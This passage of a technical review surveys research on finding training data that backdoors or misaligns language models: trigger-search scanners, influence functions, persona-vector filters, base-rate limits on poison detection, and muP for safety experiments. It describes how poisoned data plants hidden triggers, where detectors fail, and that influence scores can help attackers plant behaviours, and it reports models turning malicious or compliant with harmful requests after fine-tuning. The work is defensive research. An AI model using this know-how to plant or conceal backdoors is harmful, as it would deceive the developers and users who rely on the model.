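| LESS | 0.59–0.73 | 0.05–0.11 |
| RepT | 0.997–1.000 | 1.000 |

LESS compares gradient directions after adjusting the training gradients as the optimizer does. It did fairly well on harmful answers but little better than chance on the backdoor. RepT, the method the paper introduces, was close to perfect on both.

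The researchers attribute this to how similar the clean and poisoned examples in the backdoor test were. A gradient over all the weights reflects everything the model could learn from an example, and most of that has nothing to do with the trigger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gradient has one part for answering instructions in general and another for the link between the trigger and the response. A clean example has the gradient (10, 0), while a poisoned example and the query both have (10, 1). Their dot products with the query are 100 for the clean example and 101 for the poisoned one. A clean example with a slightly longer gradient, (11, 0), scores 110, which is higher than the poisoned example. In practice, lengths vary a lot, partly because short responses tend to produce long gradients. Comparing only directions removes this problem, but the clean and poisoned examples then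 score 0.995 and 1, and a difference in topic could easily outweigh such a small gap.

RepT uses a narrower signal. It combines the model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt, when the model has read the trigger but has not started to answer, with the gradient at the first token of the response, calculated with respect to the internal activity instead of the weights. It then ranks training examples by how closely the direction of this combined vector matches the query's. If the trigger strongly affects the activity at that point, the vectors might be (1, 0) for a clean example and (1, 3) for both a poisoned example and the query. The clean example's similarity to the query is then 0.32 and the poisoned example's is 1, so the two are easy to tell apart. RepT also took under half an hour for a 7-billion-parameter model with all its weights fine-tuned, compared with 140 hours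 for LESS.

The near-perfect score overstates how well RepT would do against a careful attacker. Every poisoned prompt carried the same short marker, and so did the query. Once someone recognised the marker as the trigger, a keyword search would also have found all the poisoned examples, but the paper did not compare RepT with keyword search.

The Qwen3-8B experiment was harder because the trigger also appeared in harmless examples. A method that compared only internal activity had an AUPRC of 0.49, with large differences between training runs. It flagged 21% of the harmless examples that contained the trigger, twice the rate of random selection. TracIn, using the logit of the answer, flagged 0.1% of them. The activity-only method left out the gradient that RepT adds, so this was not a direct test of RepT. On Llama 3.1 8B, the order was reversed, with an AUPRC of 0.63 for the activity-only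 method and 0.46 for TracIn. Defenders can't yet know in advance which method will work better on a given backdoor.

### Defences that need no known trigger

If nobody has seen the behaviour, the defender can examine the finished model for signs of a backdoor. The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) works without knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. It relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise their poisoning data. It first gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training text and picks out suspicious strings, then ranks them by whether the model's attention to them is unusual and whether they make its output much less random. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports a low false-positive rate. The scanner needs access to the weights and works best on backdoors that always produce the same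 output.

Subtler backdoors may leak less. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor tied to a topic. Of 512 outputs sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The paper tested only the scanner's first step, but the later steps can only rank what the first one finds.

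*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test with about 800 backdoored models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean model for comparison. The simplest method, which did best, added each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the behaviour appeared. It ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the candidate list and inserted every candidate in the position the trigger had in training, so a real defender would do worse. Three methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it, and instead found strings that would make the model misbehave even without a backdoor.

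Those strings are a problem for the simple method too, because they crowd the top of its ranking. Hughes and colleagues filtered out many of them using second derivatives. They chose this approach partly because Keenan and colleagues, who had adapted the Bayesian influence function to flag suspicious inputs, had found unusual signatures in poisoned models. Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly a change in the input affects the gradient of the behaviour with respect to the weights. When a model refuses a request, the refusal depends heavily on certain weights. A planted trigger seems to route the computation around those weights, which lowers the measure. Keeping only the candidates that lowered it by at least 20% removed most of the false hits and kept nearly all the planted triggers. Second derivatives were therefore useful for checking candidates but not for finding them, and no method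 found every backdoor.

A developer can also try to remove a backdoor without finding its source. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) tested such a defence on Llama 2 7B against backdoors triggered by a natural phrase, without tuning the defence to that phrase. The attack's success rate fell from 83.5% to zero for backdoors that produced toxic replies, and from 89.4% to 1.4% for those that produced refusals.

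Another option is to monitor the model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which linear probes detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Some of these probes were trained on general contrasts that did not include the trigger. The paper cautions that the signal may differ in other model families or in backdoors designed to evade a probe.

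Filtering the data before training would avoid the problem altogether. *SCOUT* (2025) trains a temporary model on the fine-tuning data, looks for words with an unusually consistent effect on its predictions, and removes the examples that contain them before the final training run. This makes training take about 19% to 32% longer. But *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that some planted fine-tuning data survived all 11 data-level defences it tested, and recommends auditing the trained model as well.

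### One correct flag in 4,000

Even an excellent detector runs into trouble when poison is very rare. Suppose that a pretraining corpus has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned. The detector catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the clean ones. It then flags

- 250 × 0.99 ≈ 248 poisoned documents
- 999,999,750 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000 clean documents

so only about one flag in 4,000 is right. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in four million.

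The same detector is far more useful on a smaller dataset. The table assumes 250 poisoned examples each time:

| Dataset | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 fine-tuning examples | 248 | 5 | 98% |
| 940,000 fine-tuning examples | 248 | 940 | 21% |
| 1 billion pretraining documents | 248 | 1,000,000 | 0.02% |

The first row matches the size of the backdoor test in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, so a good result there is weak evidence of how a method would perform on a pretraining corpus. The second row is about the size of a full public fine-tuning set, and a small team could read all 1,188 flagged examples in a few days. Gradient scoring is now fast enough for sets of this size. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) processed all 939,343 examples of one in about an hour on eight GPUs. Influence scores can also help attackers,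 because knowing which examples most strongly produce a behaviour makes it easier to plant as well as to remove.

For a pretraining corpus, the developer could delete everything flagged without reading it. In the example, this would remove only 0.1% of the documents and leave two or three poisoned ones, far fewer than the 100 with which the attack failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Low precision therefore matters much less for deletion than for investigation. But real filters often raise far more false alarms than the one in the example. According to *SAGE* (2026), filters that assume little about the attack tend to throw out large amounts of clean data. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) describes a filter for a system that recognises spoken commands. The filter usually removed over 98% of the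 poison, but also up to 8% of the clean data. At 8%, a developer would lose 80 million documents out of a billion, possibly including much of the unusual text that a model most needs to see.

A second check on the flagged documents would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would cut the million false alarms to 1,000 and keep 245 of the poisoned documents, so about one in five of the remaining flagged documents would be poisoned. A second check that responds to the same oddities as the first would help much less. The defender could also look for groups among the flagged documents, because a few hundred that share a rare phrase stand out even among a million. This fails if the trigger is a topic rather than a phrase.

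Influence scores could provide the second check, because the compute-heavy step of calculating gradients would then cover a million documents instead of a billion. They would still need a query, meaning an example of the behaviour to trace. For pretraining data, attribution is therefore mainly useful for investigating a backdoor after something else has exposed it. A fine-tuning set is small enough to score in full for each behaviour that worries the developer.

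## Finding data that makes a model misaligned or dangerous

Most harmful training data was not planted by an attacker. A developer might fine-tune a model on code with security holes, on a public instruction set that weakens its refusals, or on web text that explains how to make a weapon. There is no trigger to look for, but the developer can usually see the bad behaviour and use it as the query that data attribution needs. The victim of a backdoor often lacks such a query.

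The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. Models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. The advice shares almost no words with the code, so a keyword search would not connect them.

### Tracing a trait instead of a reply

An influence function usually starts from a single reply, which can make its results misleading. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a misaligned model that answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The training data that ranked highest for this reply involved legal terms, tax relief and food. These topics matched the reply's incidental details but had little to do with its malice.

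Kowal and colleagues therefore replaced the reply with a persona vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that tracks a character trait such as "evil" or sycophancy (flattering the user). Chen, Arditi and colleagues had shown in *Persona Vectors* (2025) that such directions can identify fine-tuning data that will push a model towards a trait. If v is the direction and a is the activity at one layer, the strength of the trait is the dot product v · a. Concept Influence estimates how giving a training example more weight would change v · a on a test prompt:

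score = −(gradient of v · a) × (inverse Hessian) × (example gradient).

With this sign, a positive score means the example strengthens the trait. For the revenge question, the top-ranked data now involved conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression.

### How a simple probe score approximates influence

Persona vectors also give scores that are much quicker to compute because they need no gradients. Kowal and colleagues derive these scores from Concept Influence. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the activity with respect to the weights, and let g be the gradient of the training example's loss with respect to the activity.

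1. By the chain rule, the gradient of v · a is Jᵀv, with J measured on the test prompt. The example gradient is Jᵀg, with J measured on the training example.
2. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which ignores curvature. The score becomes −vᵀMg, where M is the test prompt's J times the transpose of the training example's J.
3. Replace M with the identity matrix too. This leaves −v · g.
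4. Training on the example moves the activity in roughly the direction −g, towards the activity for the training response. So replace −g with the activity for the training response minus the activity for the model's own response to the same prompt. The result, v · (a for the training response − a for the model's response), is the **projection difference** that Chen and colleagues used.
5. Leave out the model's own response. The score is now just v · a for the training response, which Kowal and colleagues call the **vector filter**.

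Kowal and colleagues describe the quick scores as first-order approximations of Concept Influence, but only the first step of the derivation is ordinary calculus. The other steps replace one quantity with a simpler one, and the derivation does not bound the error.

The third step makes the strongest assumption. M describes how far a change learned on the training example carries over to the test prompt. Setting M to the identity assumes that a change that shifts the model's activity on a maths problem shifts it equally on a question about revenge.

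The last step can reverse a ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training response A measures 6 along the "evil" direction and the model's own response to the same prompt measures 5. Training response B measures 4, and the model's own response to that prompt measures 0. The vector filter ranks A higher, but the projection difference is 1 for A and 4 for B, so it ranks B higher. The model already answers much as A does, so training on A would teach it little.

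Each shortcut saves time. Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 examples:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

The first two figures don't include computing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is wider. The projection difference takes longer than the vector filter mainly because the model has to generate its own response to every training prompt.

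### Filtering four half-bad datasets

To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues used four datasets, each half good examples and half bad. The bad halves were extreme political opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice, and wrong solutions to school maths problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset, and a language model rated the results for evil and sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked examples and retrained.

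Removing the highest-scoring examples made the models substantially less evil or sycophantic, and training on only those examples made them more so. Training on the top 10% to 20% could produce a more evil model than training on the full dataset. Qwen scored about 1 for evil after training on all the code examples, and roughly ten times that after training on a selected subset.

For evil in Qwen, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The quick scores beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the bad examples resemble the bad behaviour. On the maths mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely, as one would expect if the third step of the derivation breaks down when the training and test subjects are far apart. For sycophancy, however, the projection difference did best on two of Qwen's datasets.

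Kowal and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The vector filter gave the best result. When trained on only the 5% of the data that the filter ranked safest, the model still scored 67 for following instructions, and its evil score was 0.8.

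A language model that reads the examples is a stronger rival. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. They removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked as worst, then retrained:

| Method | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
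| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Change in activity during fine-tuning | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Linear probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

Removing the examples EK-FAC selected worked little better than removing examples at random, while removing those the judge selected eliminated the problem. But the test favoured the judge, because bad financial advice is easy to recognise. Attribution is more useful when all the examples are bad and the developer needs to know which ones matter, or when none of them looks bad.

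### When every example is bad

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples, all of them wrong advice about cars, careers or education, then asked it 44 unrelated questions. After training on the career advice, about 45% of its answers were misaligned.

Removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed that rate. Removing the 20% that EK-FAC ranked as most influential lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The team trained 12 models for each filter, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. They repeated the test with WildGuard, a classifier that recognises harmful text. Removing the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%.

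Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples into ten groups by influence and trained a separate model on each. Compared with a model trained on a random tenth of the data, the model trained on the most influential group had a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher, and the one trained on the least influential group had a rate about 20 points lower. Gradient similarity ranked the examples nearly as well as EK-FAC.

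These results are hard to reconcile with EK-FAC's poor performance in Rosser and Lee's test. The query may explain part of the difference. Paulo and colleagues gave misaligned and aligned answers opposite signs so that features common to all answers, such as being written in English, would cancel out.

The researchers could not explain what made the influential examples so harmful. They had a language model rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Influence was moderately correlated with wrongness and overconfidence, but choosing data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence. The influential examples may be more harmful partly because they teach the narrow task more strongly. A model trained on the least influential 20% also gave bad advice on the original subject less often, slightly under 80% of the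 time instead of about 95%.

The ranking also depends on the model. For career and education advice, scores from two different models were sometimes negatively correlated, while scores from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores still helped, but less than using its own scores. A developer therefore can't rely on a published list of the worst examples.

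In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) looked for the cause of emergent misalignment in individual tokens. They scored each token in the training responses by how much fine-tuning had raised its probability, which takes only forward passes and no gradients or curvature. They then fine-tuned new models without counting the loss on the high-scoring tokens. Emergent misalignment fell by a factor of 23 in a Llama model and 36 in a Qwen model, while ignoring the same number of random tokens had no effect. In Llama, the high-scoring tokens had more to do with how confidently the text stated bad advice than with its medical vocabulary, which fits the correlation with overconfidence.

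### When no example looks bad

Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can make it easier to prompt a model into giving harmful answers, even if nothing in the data is harmful. Reddy and colleagues developed their fast gradient scoring to find the examples that cause this. They only needed to rank the examples, so they used gradient similarity, computed from just the last four blocks of a 600-million-parameter model.

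The researchers first checked whether gradients connect insecure code with the misbehaviour it causes. For two models fine-tuned on such code, they compared each training example's gradient with the gradients of the model's own harmful answers. In a Mistral model, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model, the figure was only 60.4%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

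They then turned to Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning set. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset, and called the result SafeTulu. The table gives the success rate of an attack that adds an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request:

| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random 20% removed | Judge's worst 20% removed | SafeTulu |
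|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu gave the lowest rate for every model, mostly without hurting performance on other tasks. It also lowered the success rate of a second attack, which spreads the harmful request over a conversation, by 3 to 7 percentage points. These gains are useful but modest, since the first attack still worked on at least 30% of requests for the three smaller models.

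In this test, the gradient method did better than a judge, the reverse of Rosser and Lee's result. The judge was a fairly small model, Qwen 3 8B, and it rated the examples for unsafe content, but they contained little. It removed between 15.4% and 15.6% of each of three sets of maths problems, while the gradient method removed between 7.9% and 19.4%, depending on the set. A stronger judge with instructions to look for indirect effects might have done better.

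It is again unclear what the removed examples have in common. They contained failed attempts to run code, simple requests for a Python function, or word problems solved in prose more often than the remaining examples did. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately, but they call these patterns suggestive and did not test them by removing one kind of example at a time. The filter also removed 39% of a subset that includes refusals of harmful requests, so it probably removed some examples because they shared a topic with the unsafe answers, not because they had a harmful effect.

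### Habits with no separate source

Attribution can also fail because no small set of examples is responsible. In their main experiment, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned an early version of OLMo 3 7B, which had not yet learned to act as an assistant, on about 25,000 ordinary examples. They studied seven habits that appeared, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples ranked highest by EK-FAC, probes, other measures of internal activity, or a language-model judge.

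For most habits, none of the methods clearly beat removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top-ranked 10% of examples did not make the model use such phrases less. Deleting the bold markers from the training data did not stop the model from using bold. Training only on coding problems also produced all the habits except refusal, though some were weaker.

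Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already acquired most of these habits as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any assistant-style data brings out that persona. If so, the attribution scores may be correct but still useless for filtering. They used a small sample of the data and a low-compute form of fine-tuning, so full-scale training could give different results.

Refusal of harmful requests was the main exception. Filtering reduced it, and putting the removed examples back into the coding data restored it. Probes and the judge worked best. These results suggest that a model's refusals depend more on identifiable examples than its general manner does, which is encouraging for safety and fits the success of SafeTulu.

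If the persona explanation is right, the data to look for is in pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified internal features that control emergent misalignment and searched an open text collection for documents that activate them. The collection was a stand-in, because the models' developers had not published their pretraining data. They also fine-tuned models on the documents they found to test whether these would cause misalignment. According to Reddy and colleagues' summary, the documents' form mattered, particularly whether they were laid out as instructions and responses or sounded like language model output.

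### Dangerous knowledge in pretraining text

Developers may prefer that a model never learn some things, such as how to make a biological weapon. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune away its refusals. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), proposes filtering the pretraining data of such models as a safeguard that is harder to tamper with.

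A classifier is the natural tool for this kind of filtering. It reads each document and estimates whether the text covers a forbidden subject. Attribution has several disadvantages here:

- It needs a model that has already learned the dangerous material, and an example of a dangerous answer to trace. A classifier needs only a description or samples of what to exclude.
- Its main advantage is finding data that does not resemble the behaviour. Instructions for growing a pathogen usually do resemble the dangerous answer.
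- Facts are a weak point. In Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, most of the top-ranked sentences did not state the fact in question.
- The filter has to find nearly every document that teaches the material, because a model can learn it from the copies that remain. Attribution rankings are most useful near the top.

Computing power is less of an obstacle than it used to be. At the speed Reddy and colleagues reached, scoring a billion documents of similar length would take roughly 8,700 GPU-hours, which a large developer could afford.

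Attribution could still help check a classifier. If a model trained on filtered data gave a dangerous answer anyway, its developers could trace the answer to find documents the classifier had missed. The answer might also come from ordinary biology texts, which few developers would want to delete.

### Faults in released models

Developers and outside researchers have traced real faults to training data, but the clearest accounts from 2026 use simpler tools than influence functions. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examined a fault that nobody had planted in OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. After preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of accepted and rejected responses, OLMo began to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

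Goodfire, an interpretability company, built a probe by averaging the difference in internal activity between complying and refusing responses to 150 such requests. It then looked for training pairs in which the accepted and rejected responses differed in the same direction. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining cut harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels instead cut harmful responses by 78%. The probe did better than a gradient method and a language-model judge at this scale, but both did better than the probe when Goodfire removed the smallest number of pairs.

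Twenty language models had written the responses in the dataset. The largest improvement came from removing the data from the four worst models, which cut harmful responses by 84% and did not require ranking individual pairs.

In September, Ai2 (2026) described a similar investigation of its newer model, Olmo 3. Preference training had made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests, for instance when they were framed as fiction, and Goodfire traced part of the change to individual preference pairs. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* presents the method, which is meant to predict such changes before training. The method also showed that the model had become more willing to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change nobody would have thought to test for. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) does describe the use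 of influence functions, but to trace a capability, social reasoning, rather than a fault.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins so often. OpenAI first noticed that its "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Staff then used a coding agent to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward for sounding nerdy favoured the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. The behaviour spread beyond that personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's outputs as fine-tuning data.

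A word search found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained the creature words. An influence function might have found the same examples, but its ranking of the fine-tuning data would not have revealed the reward that kept producing them.

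## How theory improves the design of experiments

Nearly all the evidence on harmful training data comes from experiments in which researchers train several models under different conditions and compare them. Theory can help researchers remove a confounding factor from such experiments (a second difference between the models that might explain the result), decide what to measure and when, and commit to a prediction that could turn out wrong.

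### Why the best learning rate depends on width

Comparisons between models of different sizes are often confounded. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, lists studies in which larger models were more sycophantic or easier to poison, others in which they were harder to provoke into harmful answers, and others that found no trend. Some comparisons of this kind may partly reflect training settings, because a learning rate that works well for a small model can work badly for a large one.

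A neuron in a hidden layer (one between the input and the output) adds up n signals, each multiplied by a weight, where n is the network's width. The weights start random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the sum grows only as √n. But a training step changes the weights in a direction that depends on the signals, so the changes tend to push the sum the same way. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales the gradients so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η. If each signal is about 1 in size, one step can change the sum by about η × n.

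With a learning rate of 0.01, that is 2.56 at width 256 but about 82 at width 8,192. The wider network overshoots, so it needs a lower rate. Maximal update parameterization (muP) divides the hidden-layer rate by the increase in width:

η(n) = η(256) × 256/n

At width 8,192 this gives 0.01 × 256/8,192 = 0.0003125, or about 0.0003, and one step again changes the sum by 2.56.

Lowering the rate for the whole network would cause a different problem. The word embeddings, which turn each token into a list of numbers at the input, change by the same amount per step at any width. With a rate 32 times lower, they would hardly learn. muP therefore has a separate rule for each kind of weight. The table shows what happens when the width doubles:

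| Weights | Starting variance, standard | Starting variance, muP | Adam rate, standard | Adam rate, muP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Hidden | Halves | Halves | Same | Halves |
| Output | Halves | Quarters | Same | Halves |

Greg Yang and his collaborators set out these rules in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). They first showed the problem in a small image classifier trained with plain gradient descent, which requires slightly different muP rules. Under standard settings, the best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192. The best rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192 when they used muP.

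### Comparing small and large models

Suppose a safety team trains a small and a large model to find out whether a harmful trait grows with size, and uses the same learning rate for both. If the large model trains badly, it may show less of the trait only because it has learned less overall. With muP, the team can tune the learning rate on the small model and use the result to set an equally suitable rate for the large one.

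In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested whether filtering pretraining data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Because the larger models were deeper as well as wider, they tuned each setting on a network with the same depth as the full model but a width of 512, then used muP to carry it over to the full width.

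Filtering worked better in larger models. When Rathi and Radford hid individual medical tokens from their largest model, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. Both figures come from a curve of loss against compute for unfiltered models of different sizes. If the larger models had been badly tuned, the curve would have had the wrong slope, and filtering might have seemed to improve with scale more than it really did. Rathi and Radford didn't set out to test muP, so their results don't show how large that error would have been.

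The same precaution helps when researchers compare architectures instead of model sizes. *Block-Based Double Decoders* (2026) compared three architectures. It tuned the learning rate for each one at width 64, checked that the best rate stayed the same at larger widths, and scaled the hidden-layer rate by 64/width. No architecture could then win only because a shared learning rate suited it.

### The objection that muP is not about safety

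In the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a reader who had just studied muP expected it to be useful for training networks but did not see how it could lead to a deep understanding relevant to safety. The reader said muP only finds settings that keep the size of a network's internal signals stable. LawrenceC agreed that muP was probably not the main application of theory to safety.

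The objection is right about understanding. A developer can't use muP to find out whether a model will be honest, and it would work equally well for a dishonest one. It helps safety research by making some comparisons more trustworthy. This benefit is limited, because most of the safety experiments described so far fine-tuned models that someone else had pretrained. Meanwhile, muP saves compute for anyone who trains large models. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several openly documented language models that used variants of it, and points to signs of similar methods in Grok-2 and Llama 4.

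### Choosing which runs to make

Scaling laws help researchers decide which models to train. If loss falls as a power of compute, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, and the results form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Researchers can estimate the line from just a few small runs, spaced evenly on that graph, and then test it with one larger run.

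A comparison at a single size can pick the wrong winner. Take two invented datasets. With one unit of compute, a model trained on A has a loss of 3.0 and a model trained on B has a loss of 3.2. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 10% for A and by 15% for B:

| Compute | Loss with A | Loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.20 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 2.72 |
| 100 | 2.43 | 2.31 |

Someone who tested only the smallest model would choose A, although B is better at large scale. The slope also matters in the filtering study, where loss on medical text fell more slowly with compute in the filtered models than in the unfiltered ones, so the gap widened as the models grew.

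Canale applies the idea directly to safety by asking how the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target grows with model size N. If effort is proportional to N^α, an α below 1 means that effort grows more slowly than model size. Canale registered the analysis in advance and ran a pilot on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated dispositions. For sycophancy it was 0.89, but this estimate was too uncertain to classify. Canale used the same training recipe at every size, so the exponents may partly reflect differences in how well the recipe suited each size.

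Canale also proves that if the total effort is a sum of several power laws, a fit to small models underestimates the exponent that matters for large ones. Suppose the effort is 100 × N^0.5 + N^1.5. Between N = 1 and N = 10, it grows with an exponent of about 0.54. Between N = 1,000 and N = 10,000, the exponent is about 1.46 because the second term dominates. A study of only small models would miss this change, so researchers should test a wide range of sizes and check whether the exponent changes.

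### Choosing what to track

The sharpest curvature of the loss is worth recording during training. When every step uses the full dataset, this curvature levels off near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Theorists call this state the edge of stability. If two networks train on identical data with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001, their sharpest curvatures can therefore settle near 200 and 2,000, a tenfold difference due only to the learning rate. To measure how a change in the data affects curvature, a researcher should keep the learning rate fixed or multiply the curvature by the learning rate, which should give a value approaching 2 in both runs.

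The explanation of the plateau also affects how to interpret checkpoints. Once the curvature passes 2/η, the weights begin to oscillate across the valley. As the oscillations grow, they push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers the curvature again. Simon and colleagues describe follow-up work that separates training at this stage into a smooth path and the oscillations around it. A difference between two neighbouring checkpoints may therefore be only part of an oscillation, and averaging over several checkpoints would give a better picture of what the network is learning.

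These predictions are less precise for language models, which engineers train in small batches, usually with Adam. Simon and colleagues note that theorists have not yet fully extended the account to such training. Researchers still have to match learning rates to compare curvature fairly, but they can't assume that the product of learning rate and curvature will settle at 2.

### Choosing when to change the data

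Theory can also suggest when an intervention will have the most effect. In a linear network with two layers, given suitable data and small, suitably aligned starting weights, each pattern in the data is learned independently. If s is the pattern's strength in the data and u is how much of it the network has learned, then

du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Starting from u = 0.001, the network has half learned a pattern of strength 4 at t = 1.04, and a pattern of strength 1 only at t = 3.45. A researcher who wants to watch the weaker pattern form should save checkpoints around 3.45. To prevent it from forming, the researcher should change the data before then.

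Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical tokens when training language models was about ten times less effective if it began 40% of the way through than if it began at the start. This supports intervening early, but no theory of stages had predicted the factor of ten. The theory would be more useful if it could identify a short period when filtering matters most, like the critical period for the dog example in the network that learned about animals. Nobody can yet calculate such a period for dangerous knowledge in a language model.

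### A prediction that held

muP came from an analysis of infinitely wide networks, and it led to a prediction that could easily have failed in finite ones: that settings tuned on a narrow network would be close to the best for a wide one. *Tensor Programs V* tested this on a translation model with 40 million parameters. With the same amount of compute, the team could try five settings on the full model or 64 on a version a quarter as wide. They repeated each search 25 times and scored the translations with BLEU, a standard measure on which higher is better:

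| Method | Median BLEU |
|---|---|
| Tune the full model directly | 35.00 |
| Tune the narrow model, transfer with muP | 35.33 |
| Tune the narrow model, transfer without muP | Training diverged |

The failure without muP makes this a good test, because it rules out the possibility that any reasonable settings would have worked.

In a larger test, the team tuned a network with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. Tuning took only 7% as much compute as pretraining, and the model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model trained with GPT-3's original settings. But the two models also differed in their type of attention and numerical precision, so muP may not have caused the whole gap.

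Later work extended the evidence. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) cites an empirical study of networks of the type used in language models, with up to 10 billion parameters. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) tested diffusion models, the kind behind many image generators, with up to 18 billion parameters. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gives what it describes as the first proof, but only for linear networks, which are much simpler than the networks in these experiments.

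muP also provides a quick test for programming errors. Under muP, a wider network should do at least as well as a narrower one throughout training, and when Yang's team trained GPT-3-type networks with widths from 256 to 32,768, this was true except for a brief period early on. If a wider model falls behind early in a new experiment, the researchers have a reason to look for a bug before they pay for the full run.

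### A prediction that failed

The reasoning behind muP also leads to a prediction about the inside of the network. In one training step, a layer's output and its weights each change by some fraction of their size. muP relies on the assumption that the output's fraction divided by the weights' fraction grows as the square root of the layer's width, so the ratio should be four times as large in a layer 16 times as wide. Kosson and colleagues tested this by comparing the two fractions.

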